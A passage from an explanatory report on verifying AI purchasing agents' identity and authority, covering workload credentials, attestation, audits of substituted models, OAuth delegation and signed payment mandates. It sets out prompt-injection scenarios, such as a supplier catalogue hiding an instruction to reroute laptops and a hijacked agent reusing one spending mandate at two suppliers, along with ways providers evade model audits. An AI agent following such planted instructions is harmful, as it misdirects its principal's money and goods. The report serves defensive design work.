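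Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin reports that Amazon is now relying on contract law instead of hacking law, both in this complaint and in its block on Muse. Muse's users see a message that access by an unauthorized agent violates the conditions of use Amazon's customers have agreed to. No court has yet decided whether those conditions can force an agent to identify itself.

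### Whether agents should have to identify themselves

Amazon wants agents to be required to identify themselves, partly for safety. Kaba argues that a shop needs to monitor agents because attackers can hijack them with prompt injection, and that disguising an agent makes this harder. Educated Guesswork accepts that the attacks are real, but compares them to the security flaws found in every browser, which shops don't usually sue over. The Ninth Circuit considered Amazon's evidence limited because only one of the risks the company's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

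Amazon also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to participate. The comparison fits a company that runs its own ordering service better than it fits a browser that a customer uses to visit a shop directly.

The main objection is that a site able to identify an agent can also block it. McSherry and colleagues warn that if sites could decide which tools their visitors use, they could also forbid password managers and screen readers. For someone who can't use a mouse, an agent may be the easiest way to shop. A site could exempt assistive software, but the same agent may serve disabled and non-disabled customers, and people would have to disclose a disability to qualify for the exemption.

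However, a screen reader changes how a page reaches its user, while an agent also makes choices and spends money. This difference is a stronger argument for agents to identify themselves at checkout than when they are comparing prices.

Shops also have commercial reasons to keep agents out, because an agent can ignore sponsored products and look for a better price elsewhere. McSherry and colleagues cite an estimate that restrictions on airfare comparison services cost US travellers $7.3 billion a year. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon restricted several rivals' AI bots in August 2025 while developing its own shopping agents, one of which buys from other companies' websites. Amazon's chief executive has said that the company is talking to possible partners about outside agents. Shops' security concerns may still be valid,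 but their commercial motives are a reason not to let each shop decide alone which agents are safe.

Some automated visitors can't do their job if they announce themselves. Researchers who used browser automation to test Airbnb hosts for discrimination found that hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. A host who knew about the test could have behaved better. McSherry and colleagues use this example to argue against a broad hacking law, but it counts equally against a rule that every automated visitor must declare itself.

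*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a site tell wanted automated traffic from unwanted and limit its rate, without tying a request to a particular sender. That would answer the privacy objection but not the commercial one, because the site would still decide which traffic it wants.

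## Establishing which agent is making the request

Suppose the purchasing agent has its own account with the supplier and signs its requests. The supplier still needs to know whether the software using the account today is the agent it dealt with yesterday. This is rarely in doubt with the employee, because a person has one body that nobody can copy. An agent consists of several parts, and the company can change or copy each separately.

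### Model, configured agent and running instance

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish several things that people call an agent's identity, three of which matter here. The model is the trained artifact, mainly its weights (the numbers learned in training). The configured agent is a model set up for a job with a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs it), tools and credentials. The running instance is one process on one machine doing one piece of work. Ordinary events affect the three differently.

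| Event | Same model? | Same configured agent? | Same running instance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's vendor switches to a newer version | No | No, if the model counts as part of it | Yes |
| The company edits the system prompt and restarts the agent | Yes | No | No |
| The agent saves a note that the company prefers one brand | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| The machine restarts overnight | Yes | Yes | No |
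| The company starts a second copy | Yes | Yes | No |

The saved note is awkward. Nobody has reconfigured the agent, but it will now buy different laptops.

Which of the three the supplier needs to identify depends on what it wants to do. A spending limit applies to the configured agent. To stop a copy that has gone wrong, the supplier must identify the running instance. If researchers discover a weakness in a model, the supplier will want to know which agents use it.

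Existing standards blur some of these distinctions. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants at the IETF's 127th meeting discussed whether an OAuth client identifier stands for a piece of software or one instance of it. Flanagan also warns against collecting every available identifier, because services could use them to link one person's activities across many sites.

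### Two hundred copies and one key

Suppose the company runs 200 copies of the purchasing agent, one for each department, and all of them use the same API key. Each places about 30 orders a day, so the supplier receives about 6,000. One copy then reads a malicious web page and starts ordering laptops to an address an attacker controls.

The supplier may notice the strange address, but it can't tell which copy sent the order, because all 6,000 requests carry the same key and may all leave the company through the same network gateway. Blocking the key would also stop the 199 healthy copies, and the compromised copy can get around a block on the address by using another one. The supplier can't count the copies either, so a thief who has stolen the key could run a 201st unnoticed. Labels that each copy writes for itself don't solve these problems.

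With 200 copies of the toner script, the supplier would lose less by blocking them all, because they run the same code and a fault in one is probably in every one. The agents have the same configuration but have read different things, so one can go wrong while the rest work normally.

Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents, partly because they don't convey identity. If a company ran 200 copies of an agent, each with its own key, the supplier could block one and leave the other 199 working. But the company would need a safe way to distribute the 200 keys without anyone pasting them into configuration files.

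### How a process gets a credential

SPIFFE is a set of standards for giving running programs their own identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE uses attestation, which means it checks evidence about a program before giving it a credential. The process in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* would look roughly like this for the purchasing agent:

1. An administrator registers the agent with the company's SPIRE server. The entry pairs an identifier with the properties a process must have to receive it, which SPIRE calls selectors.
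2. A helper program on each machine proves to the server which machine it is running on. (SPIRE calls this helper an agent too, but it has nothing to do with AI.) On Amazon's cloud, for example, it presents an identity document from Amazon, and the server checks the document with Amazon.
3. The server sends the helper the entries that apply to that machine, and signs the credentials for them.
4. The purchasing agent starts up and asks the helper for a credential. It doesn't need a password or key to do this.
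5. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is asking and looks up its properties. These can include the user account it runs under. If Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, started the process, they can also include its Kubernetes service account.
6. If the properties match an entry, the helper gives the agent the credential for that entry.

The credential is either a certificate or a signed token. By default, a certificate lasts one hour and a token five minutes, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. The helper can replace them automatically, so a short lifetime creates little extra work for the company.

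A process passes these checks because of where and how it runs, not necessarily because of what its code contains. On Unix systems, SPIRE can also check the program's file path and a hash of the file (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file), but the documentation page *Agent plugin* shows that an administrator has to turn this on. Even then, the hash covers only the program that calls the model, and the model may be running at another company.

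SPIRE also doesn't automatically separate the 200 copies. It assigns identifiers by matching properties, so if all 200 copies run under the same service account, they match the same entry and get the same identifier. Copies on one machine may even receive the same certificate from the helper's cache. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity can tell instances apart without enrolling each one, but to separate these copies in SPIRE, the company has to give each one a distinguishing property, such as its own service account, and register 200 entries. Software can do this if the company decides it is worth doing.

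The supplier is outside the company, so it must first decide to accept credentials from the company's server. SPIRE lets two organisations exchange the public certificates they need to check each other's credentials. After this exchange, the supplier can verify that the company's server issued the process's credential, but it relies on the company to have chosen sensible properties for identifying the process.

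*WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), an IETF draft that expired in September, proposes a similar process for AI agents. The agent would create its own key pair and sign its request for a credential, and a go-between would add evidence from the operating system and hardware. The issuing server would check such evidence again at every renewal.

### Why a stolen token fails

A short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen access token, but a thief can still do a lot in five minutes. Proof of possession makes the token useless without the agent's private key. In OAuth's version, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key in the token, and the agent signs a new statement with the matching private key for each request.

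The IETF's WIMSE group has a similar design. As Kasselman and colleagues describe it, an order would involve these steps:

1. The agent's software holds an identity token, which the company's server has signed. The token contains the agent's identifier and public key.
2. For each order, the software creates a proof token. It names the supplier as the intended recipient and includes an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token.
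3. The software signs the proof with its private key and sends both tokens with the order.
4. The supplier checks the company's signature on the identity token, then uses the public key inside to check the proof.
5. It also checks that the proof names the right recipient, hasn't expired and doesn't reuse an old number.

A thief who copies both tokens from a log file can't use them for a new order, because the old proof has expired or its number has already appeared, and the thief can't sign another.

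A thief who intercepts the proof before it reaches the supplier has a better chance of using it, especially if the proof doesn't cover the contents of the order. In WIMSE's other method, the agent signs the request itself, including a hash of the body, so the supplier can detect any change to the order. Agents can also prove they hold their private key while setting up the encrypted connection, but that proof reaches only the first proxy or gateway that ends the connection and opens a new one.

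Proof of possession protects the token but not the key. If the 200 copies share one private key, any of them can sign, so the supplier still can't tell which copy made the request. An attacker who controls the machine may also be able to copy the key. Storing the key in a hardware security chip makes copying harder, but the attacker may still be able to use the chip while controlling the machine. Proof of possession also doesn't stop a hijacked agent from signing orders with its own key.

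### Checking the configuration

A supplier might want to know how an agent is set up as well as which process is calling. Google's A2A protocol for communication between agents provides this information in a file called an agent card, which lists the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. The publisher can sign the card. The signature shows that the card came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that the publisher writes the card and no third party has to check it. A company could therefore sign a card that describes its purchasing agent as careful when it isn't.

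Hashes of the weights and the system prompt would be more specific. If the weights' hash matches the approved one, the file is identical to the approved model. If the prompt's hash matches, nobody has removed the instruction to keep spending under $60,000. But correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt changes its hash as completely as deleting the spending limit, so somebody has to approve every edit.

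*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tests this approach in a simulation. Just before the model runs, the system compares the model, the selected tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions, and it refuses the request if anything differs. The checks run in the same process as the agent and produce no signed report, so an outside supplier would have little reason to trust them. The system doesn't repeat the checks when the request later passes to agents in another office or organisation.

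The main difficulty with hashes is that someone has to calculate them honestly. Software that misreports its model can also misreport the model's hash. A valid credential doesn't solve this problem. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that an agent can present a valid SPIFFE certificate while running a compromised model.

### What trusted hardware can attest

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's own operating system can't read or alter. The hardware can also sign a report of what it loaded there. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, explain how a user can check such a report:

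1. The hardware calculates a hash of the program as it loads.
2. The program runs and produces a response.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the program's hash and a hash of the input and response.
4. The user checks that the signature leads back to the hardware or cloud company.
5. The user calculates the hash of the published program and compares it with the one in the report, then does the same for the input and response.

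Jin and colleagues used this to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a particular safety filter. They altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the report in 100 and the response in 100, and the checks detected every change. Running in the protected area made the filter and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Creating a report took about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took five. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent.

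The report covers the filter and the code around it, but not the agent, which loads later so that its developer can keep the prompt secret. The experiments also used GPT-5.1 through an outside service. The report can show that the program contacted this service, but not which model answered.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a broader design whose reports include the agent's code, its models, any add-on weights and the user's input. To save time, Omega reuses its earlier measurements and adds only what is new.

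Running the model itself on protected hardware can have a fairly small effect on performance. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without protection. With 64 requests at once, protection reduced total output by 2.9% and increased the wait for the first word by 16%. With a single request, it reduced output by 15%.

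The user still has to trust the hardware company's keys and designs. The attestation report describes the software as it was at launch, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, and its value depends on an up-to-date list of approved versions. The provider also has to offer attestation, and many customers will have only the answers to judge by.

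### Auditing a model from its answers

Most companies rent their agent's model from a provider and can't see which model is actually running. The provider could save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores its numbers less precisely. This substitution matters more to the company than to the laptop supplier, because the company may have tested its purchasing agent with one model, and those tests are weak evidence of how the agent will behave with another.

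Some services do seem to make such substitutions. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without explaining where they get it. They checked 24 endpoints, eight models at each of three popular resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's style of answering with that of known models, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues say a fingerprint match supports a claim about which model is running but doesn't prove it. They don't extend their results to the 14 resellers they didn't test this way.

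Asking a model what it is doesn't work well. Cai and colleagues used system prompts to tell three models that weren't Llama that they were, and the models usually said they were Llama. They also trained classifiers to distinguish text by original models from text by quantized versions, but accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as chance.

Statistical tests do better, at least against a provider that always cheats. Model equality testing compares a batch of answers from the service with a batch from a trusted copy of the model. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that, with about ten samples per prompt, the test's median detection rate across a range of changes was 77.4%. But a provider can use the cheaper model for only some answers. When Cai and colleagues used a quantized model for 20% of answers, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest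 provider.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed for this kind of partial cheating. Its auditor needs the weights of the claimed model but only text from the provider:

1. The auditor sends 200 different prompts and collects the answers.
2. It runs the claimed model on its own machine and measures how surprising each answer is. A token (a word or part of a word) is more surprising the less likely the model was to choose it.
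3. Each answer gets a score, z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.
4. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore looks for the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at which the scores come closest to adding up to zero.
5. It counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the provider if there are too many.

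To set the limit, the auditor runs the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates thousands of honest audits. For each configuration, it finds the count that 95% of honest audits don't exceed, then uses the highest of these counts.

The developers tested the method on 26 apparently honest endpoints serving two open models. The worst false-alarm rate was 6.9%. That is acceptable for one audit but a nuisance for regular monitoring, since 12 independent audits at that rate would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm. When a provider substituted another model in 10% of answers, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost under $0.16 in provider charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

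In the other three settings, the substitute was an earlier version of the claimed model. In one pair of tests, the audit caught this older model 69% of the time when it came from an outside provider, and never when it came from the developer's own platform. Whether an audit works can therefore depend on how the provider runs the substitute as well as on which model it is.

Auditors don't have the weights of closed models, so *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares a reseller's one-token answers with answers from a source the auditor trusts, such as the vendor's own service. The audit uses a few hundred tokens at most. The comparison can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest vendor, because the vendor supplies the reference answers. Providers can also try to recognise audit questions and send only those to the real model.

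### Repeating the calculation

An auditor with the weights can also repeat the calculation and compare the results, though an exact match is unlikely. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with randomness turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model. Small rounding differences between chips and software can change one token, which may then change every later token.

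*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by measuring how far each token is from the expected one. The provider and the auditor agree on a random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The auditor then runs the provider's answer through its own copy of the model and calculates a score for every possible next token. The auditor would have chosen the token with the highest score. If the provider chose a different one, the auditor records the gap between the two scores.

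Suppose the auditor's best token scores 12.31 and the provider's token scores 12.30. Rounding could easily explain the 0.01 gap. A score of 9.10 would be much harder to explain, although one such token proves little. The auditor therefore averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with honest runs on different chips and software. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest.

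The method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Detecting a milder form, which stores only the model's working memory less precisely, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, the standard version of the test couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 after the auditors allowed for differences between types of chip. Allowing for more legitimate variation makes small dishonest changes harder to detect.

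A second version compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. But the provider has to record the snapshots, and they don't show that the model generated the text. A provider could write any text, run it through the right model afterwards and submit matching snapshots.

### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Customers of a closed model don't have its weights or hidden prompts, so they can't repeat the calculation. A zero-knowledge proof would let the provider show that it calculated correctly without revealing either. The usual objection is that these proofs are too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

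*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the calculation. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights, hidden prompts and rules for choosing tokens without revealing them. After each answer, it proves that the sampled parts were correct. Each part starts from the numbers the provider recorded and has its own allowance for rounding, so small errors don't build up from one part to the next. None of about 3.8 million checks of honest calculations failed.

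If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the verifier samples k parts, the chance of missing every bad part is (1 − σ)^k. With half the work wrong, a verifier taking 20 samples would miss every bad part less than once in a million attempts. The default is much higher, at 315 samples, because a dishonest provider could privately retry until a proof happened to pass.

With this default, a provider can still fake just under half the work without being detected. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Even with only 153 samples, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, though checking one kind of proof takes only about ten milliseconds. The method could suit occasional checks of important answers, but it would be slow for an agent that calls a much larger model hundreds of times while buying laptops.

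What the proof covers also matters. Some systems prove a simplified version of the calculation, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) acknowledges that its proofs don't show that the original run took place. Song's proofs cover the arithmetic the provider actually uses. They show that the provider has a valid record of the calculation, but not which machine produced it.

### What the agent reads after it passes

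Suppose the purchasing agent passes all these checks at 9:00 in the morning. At 9:14 it opens the second supplier's catalogue, where an attacker has hidden an instruction for purchasing agents to use a different delivery address. The agent follows it. Its private key, process, weights and system prompt have not changed, so it would pass again if the supplier repeated every check at 9:15.

Some of the methods do cover what the model reads. Omega's reports include the user's input, and Song's proofs cover text that the provider adds to the request. These reports and proofs could show that the approved model processed the hidden sentence correctly, but not that the sentence came from someone other than the employee or that the agent should have ignored it.

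Attackers can hijack conventional programs after authentication too. If the toner script had a bug, an attacker might take control of it through a malformed message from a printer, and the script would still have a valid certificate. Security researchers have worked on this problem for years. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites work by Kil and colleagues, who argued for checking a program's state while it runs and not only when it starts.

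But an attacker needs a flaw to hijack the script, and an engineer can fix the flaw once somebody finds it. The attack also usually makes the script do something its code doesn't allow, such as jumping to instructions the attacker supplied. A check of the running program can look for that, because the code defines normal operation. Such a check wouldn't detect the hijacked agent, because the agent's software runs as written and changing its plans in response to something it has read is part of its job, as when it found the second supplier.

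An AI agent can mistake text it reads for an instruction. The closest comparison is to attacks such as SQL injection, in which a program mistakes text from a web form for a database command. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but a language model receives both as text in the same context, so the same fix isn't available.

*Attestation is All You Need* proposes changing what the system attests. Its design, AEGIS, checks whether the actions of an agent on a shared supercomputer fit constraints based on the job it has permission to do. A similar check on the laptop order would compare the new delivery address with what the employee authorized, even if the agent's credentials were valid.

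## Checking whose authority the agent carries

Once a supplier knows which agent is calling, it still has to find out whether the agent may place this order. A certificate can show that the request comes from purchasing agent 12, but not that any employee asked for laptops or that the employee who asked may spend $60,000. The supplier also needs to know who the agent's principal is and to see the grant, the principal's statement of what the agent may do. It can't rely on the request alone, because any agent could write "on behalf of the finance director" in one.

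### What it means to speak for someone

Computer scientists worked out the logic of acting on another's authority long before AI agents existed. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), Lampson, Abadi and colleagues built a theory around a relation they called "speaks for". A speaks for B, written A ⇒ B, if we can treat anything A says as though B had said it too. A and B can be people, machines, programs or encryption keys.

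Suppose the supplier receives an order for 25 laptops signed with a key K. Call the purchasing agent P and the employee E.

1. The company has certified that K ⇒ P, so the supplier can conclude that P ordered 25 laptops.
2. To conclude that E ordered them, the supplier also needs to know that P ⇒ E.
3. Under the theory's "handoff" rule, the supplier can believe this if it comes from E, or from someone who already speaks for E. It can't take P's word for it.

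The credentials and attestation described earlier settle only step 1.

Letting a purchasing agent P speak for an employee E on everything (P ⇒ E) would give it far too much authority, because the supplier would have to treat the agent's request for a higher credit limit as the employee's own. Lampson and colleagues also allow a weaker version that covers only certain statements, such as requests to read one file. With this version, the employee could let the agent speak for them only about laptop orders.

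They also define "B for A", their term for delegation, which requires both parties to agree. A delegates the authority, and B accepts it and quotes A when using it.

Lampson and colleagues gave these delegations a short lifetime, say 30 minutes, after which B must ask A to renew. This works while A is logged in. For jobs that continue after the user logs out, they suggested a service that would renew the delegation on the user's behalf, but they hadn't worked out the details. The laptop purchase becomes such a job once the employee goes home.

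### The confused deputy

A program with several valid grants can still use the wrong one. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, in the same directory as its billing records. The compiler had permission to write in that directory because it saved usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because it had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

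The operating system had identified the compiler correctly, but the compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using. It should have written the user's output with the user's authority, which didn't cover the billing file.

Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file because the user wouldn't have one.

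A purchasing agent can similarly become a confused deputy. Suppose the company lets the agent edit its list of approved suppliers. An employee who isn't allowed to edit the list asks the agent to add a friend's shop, and the agent does so using its own permission. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, predicts that AI agents will greatly increase the number of confused deputies and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

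Capabilities would probably help less here than at Tymshare. The compiler's code determined which reference it used for each file, whereas a language model with access to both references selects one as it runs and may select the wrong one. It is safer for the program around the model to supply only the references that the current user's request justifies.

### Tokens that name the employee and the agent

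With OAuth, the grant reaches the supplier as an access token. Here is a simplified token for the laptop order that uses impersonation:

```
{
  "issuer":   "company login server",
  "audience": "laptop supplier",
  "subject":  "employee 4471",
  "scope":    "order-laptops",
  "expires":  "10:00"
}
```

A delegation token for the same order has one more field:

```
{
  "issuer":   "company login server",
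  "audience": "laptop supplier",
  "subject":  "employee 4471",
  "actor":    "purchasing agent 12",
  "scope":    "order-laptops",
  "expires":  "10:00"
}
```

The standard for these tokens is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. Only the delegation token lets the supplier distinguish the agent from the employee.

The actor field lets the supplier treat the agent differently from the employee, for example by holding the agent's orders above $20,000 for review while accepting the employee's immediately. The field doesn't narrow the permission itself. A delegation token that includes it can still allow far more than an impersonation token without it, which may have a tight scope and expire within a minute.

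*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) lists three things a third party should be able to verify: that the requester is an AI agent, that it is acting for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs for specific actions. The agent's credentials give stronger evidence for some of these than for others.

| What the agent presents | Is it an AI agent? | Whom is it acting for? | What may it do? |
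|---|---|---|---|
| Its own certificate | Only if the certificate or the supplier's records include this | Unknown | Unknown |
| The impersonation token | Hidden | The employee | Order laptops |
| The delegation token | Only if the token classifies the actor | The employee | Order laptops |

The delegation token may not show whether the requester is an AI agent, a human assistant or a conventional program. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft by McGuinness (2026), adds a field that classifies the actor and distinguishes between the registered application, the person who gave the authority and the actor using it. According to McGuinness, existing standards provide the necessary components but no consistent way to combine them, so companies rely on their own conventions. A supplier with many customers might therefore have to interpret several versions of the same token.

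### How an agent gets a delegation token

Token exchange lets the agent's software trade evidence about the employee and the agent for a token that names both. For the laptop order it would work like this:

1. The employee logs in and approves the job. The software receives a token that identifies the employee, which can include a "may act" field naming the purchasing agent as a permitted representative.
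2. The software obtains a second token that identifies the agent.
3. It sends both tokens to the authorization server, along with the supplier's name and the scope it wants.
4. The server validates the tokens. It then uses the "may act" field and the company's policy to decide whether this agent may represent this employee.
5. If so, the server issues a new token for the supplier, with the employee as subject and the agent as actor.
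6. The agent's software presents the new token with the order, and the supplier checks it.

If the software sends only the employee's token, the result can only be impersonation. Sending its own token as well doesn't guarantee delegation, because Jones and colleagues let the authorization server decide whether the new token names both parties.

Suppose an agent needs to place orders with one supplier but only read prices at another. If it requests one token covering both permissions and both suppliers, the token will let it place orders and read prices at both. The agent can avoid this by requesting a separate token for each supplier, with only the permission it needs there.

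The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old and new tokens. If the company cancels the employee's original token, the new one may keep working until it expires unless the company has built a way to cancel it too.

Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single step of delegation like this one well, unlike longer chains.

### Asking the employee on another device

The employee may be away when the agent finds the second supplier. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, provide a way to ask for approval on a separate device, usually a phone. The method, known as CIBA, was meant for situations such as a bank teller checking a customer's identity. With an agent, it would go like this:

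1. The agent's software authenticates itself to the employee's identity provider, which is the service that handles the employee's logins. It sends the scope it wants and something that identifies the employee, such as an email address.
2. The provider replies with a request number and a time limit, which is two minutes in the standard's example.
3. The provider contacts the employee's phone. The employee logs in there and approves or refuses the request.
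4. The software finds out the result by asking the provider at intervals or waiting for a notification.
5. If the employee has approved, the software receives an access token.

The request can include a short "binding message", such as a random code, which appears on both the phone and the device that started the request. A customer paying at a shop terminal can compare the two codes. An agent on a distant server has no screen in front of the employee, so there may be nothing to compare. The software could put "15 laptops, $23,400" in the message instead, but the standard doesn't limit the resulting token to that order.

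Providers can also require a secret user code, to stop strangers from sending prompts to the employee's phone. The software must ask the employee for this code each time and may not store it. An agent working alone would therefore have to get the code from the employee before it could ask the provider to send a prompt.

Otsuka and colleagues argue that CIBA can't keep up with autonomous agents. Whether it can depends on what needs approval and how many people share the work. The 200 purchasing agents described earlier place about 6,000 orders a day. If each department has its own approver, each approver gets 30 prompts a day, which is tedious but possible. One person approving all 6,000 at 20 seconds each would need more than 33 hours a day. Approving every page an agent opens would be impractical in either case.

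### Signed mandates for a purchase

A token with the scope "order-laptops" allows any laptop order until the token expires. A signed mandate can be much more specific. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates because today's payment systems, according to AP2's website, assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted site.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types. A checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy these items, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Each has an open form, which sets limits on a future purchase, and a closed form, which covers one exact purchase. (The launch version had an Intent Mandate for the request and a Cart Mandate for the final purchase, according to Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce*.)

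If the employee will be away, the order for 25 laptops could work as follows:

1. The agent drafts open mandates with limits, such as "laptops only" and "no more than $60,000", and adds its own public key.
2. A "trusted surface" shows these limits to the employee and obtains a signature. This is a screen controlled by conventional code, with no language model involved.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier signs a record of it, called the checkout.
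4. The agent's software calculates a hash of the checkout, puts it in closed mandates and signs them with the agent's private key.
5. The company that holds the card details checks the payment mandates and releases a payment credential.
6. The supplier checks the signatures and the hash, tests the basket against every limit in the open checkout mandate, and completes the sale.

The hash ties the agent's signature to one basket, so the supplier must reject the order if anyone alters the basket, and nobody can reuse the closed mandate for another one. If the employee's limits include the company's delivery address, the supplier can also catch an agent that has followed instructions on a malicious web page to send the laptops elsewhere. Without that limit, the order could pass every check.

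The process is simpler when the employee is present, because they approve the exact basket. AP2 notes that an ordinary checkout page can often do the same job, so mandates are most useful when the employee is absent. Instead of verifying the employee's own key, the supplier may rely on a list of trusted agent providers. It then depends on the provider to have obtained the employee's consent properly.

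If the agent splits the order between two suppliers, it needs a second mandate for the other 15 laptops, because AP2 doesn't let an agent use one open mandate for several different purchases. But AP2 relies on the agent to follow this rule, even though it treats the agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent could show the same $60,000 mandate to both suppliers and order $35,500 of laptops from each. Both orders would be under the limit, but together they would total $71,000. Neither supplier can see the other's order, so a payment company would have to notice the reuse.

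*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy for this, using their own company's product, ChainIT. The system reserves part of the budget before it authorizes a payment, so two simultaneous requests can't spend the same money. It also ties each human approval to a hash of the exact transaction, including the payee, destination and amount. This protects conventional payments too. In one of the paper's examples, two managers approve a payment on a screen that doesn't match the file the company later sends to the bank.

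### Turning an instruction into a permission

All these methods require someone to decide beforehand what the agent may do. An instruction to "buy 40 suitable laptops for up to $60,000" contains a quantity and a price limit that software can enforce, but "suitable" has no exact equivalent in a list of scopes. The employee or the agent has to choose a scope to represent it, and each choice has drawbacks.

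| Permission | What it wrongly allows | What it wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Place any order | 40 gaming laptops for $140,000 | Nothing |
| Laptops up to $60,000 from any supplier | 40 worn-out machines from a dishonest shop | Chargers sold separately |
| Laptops up to $60,000 from the usual supplier | 40 laptops with the wrong keyboard | The 15 laptops from the second supplier |
| 40 of one named model at $1,420 | Very little | Any substitute when stock runs out |

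A longer list of rules would help, but the employee would have to think of each problem in advance. In the OpenID Foundation paper, South says that approving a flexible agent's permissions beforehand conflicts with least privilege. The agent needs room to look for alternatives, and any permission broad enough for that will also allow some purchases the employee doesn't want.

Limits that the employee puts only in the prompt are weaker still. South and colleagues give the example of a traveller who types credit card details into an agent's prompt and asks the agent to stay within a budget. The traveller then relies on the model to obey the budget and resist attacks. They recommend that the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit itself. The limit is then also visible to the service, which it wouldn't be if it appeared only in the prompt.

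They also propose translating permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit, but someone still has to judge whether the translation is right. Under AP2, the agent works out what the user wants and drafts the mandate, and the specification doesn't define how it does so. If the agent thinks refurbished laptops are suitable, it may draft a mandate that permits them. A careful employee might notice that the draft doesn't mention the laptops' condition, but a missing limit is easy to overlook.

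A valid grant therefore can't show that the employee meant to make this particular purchase. The supplier can check the purchase against the limits the employee signed, but those may leave out something the employee cares about. AP2 slightly overstates what its limits do when it describes them as letting the supplier check a purchase against the user's intent. Otsuka and colleagues call that check "semantic intent verification" and list it among the problems that no current technology solves.

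The company can reduce the gap by asking for approval later. At 9:00 the employee can't sensibly approve a second supplier that nobody has found yet. By 9:20 the agent could present two exact baskets, 25 laptops for $35,500 and 15 for $23,400, and the employee could approve both in about a minute. Until then, the agent would need permission only to search. This works much better for an occasional large purchase than for restocking a department every night, where the company has to settle for general limits and accept some unwanted orders.

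### Agents that serve several people

So far the agent has answered to one employee, but a company might put a purchasing agent in a group chat where a manager can spend up to $60,000 and an intern up to $500. If the manager asks it to find laptops and the intern replies, "Add five monitors and go ahead," it isn't obvious whose authority the agent should use.

The company could set the agent's permissions in several ways:

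- **Everything that anyone in the group may do.** The intern can then spend $60,000 by asking the agent.
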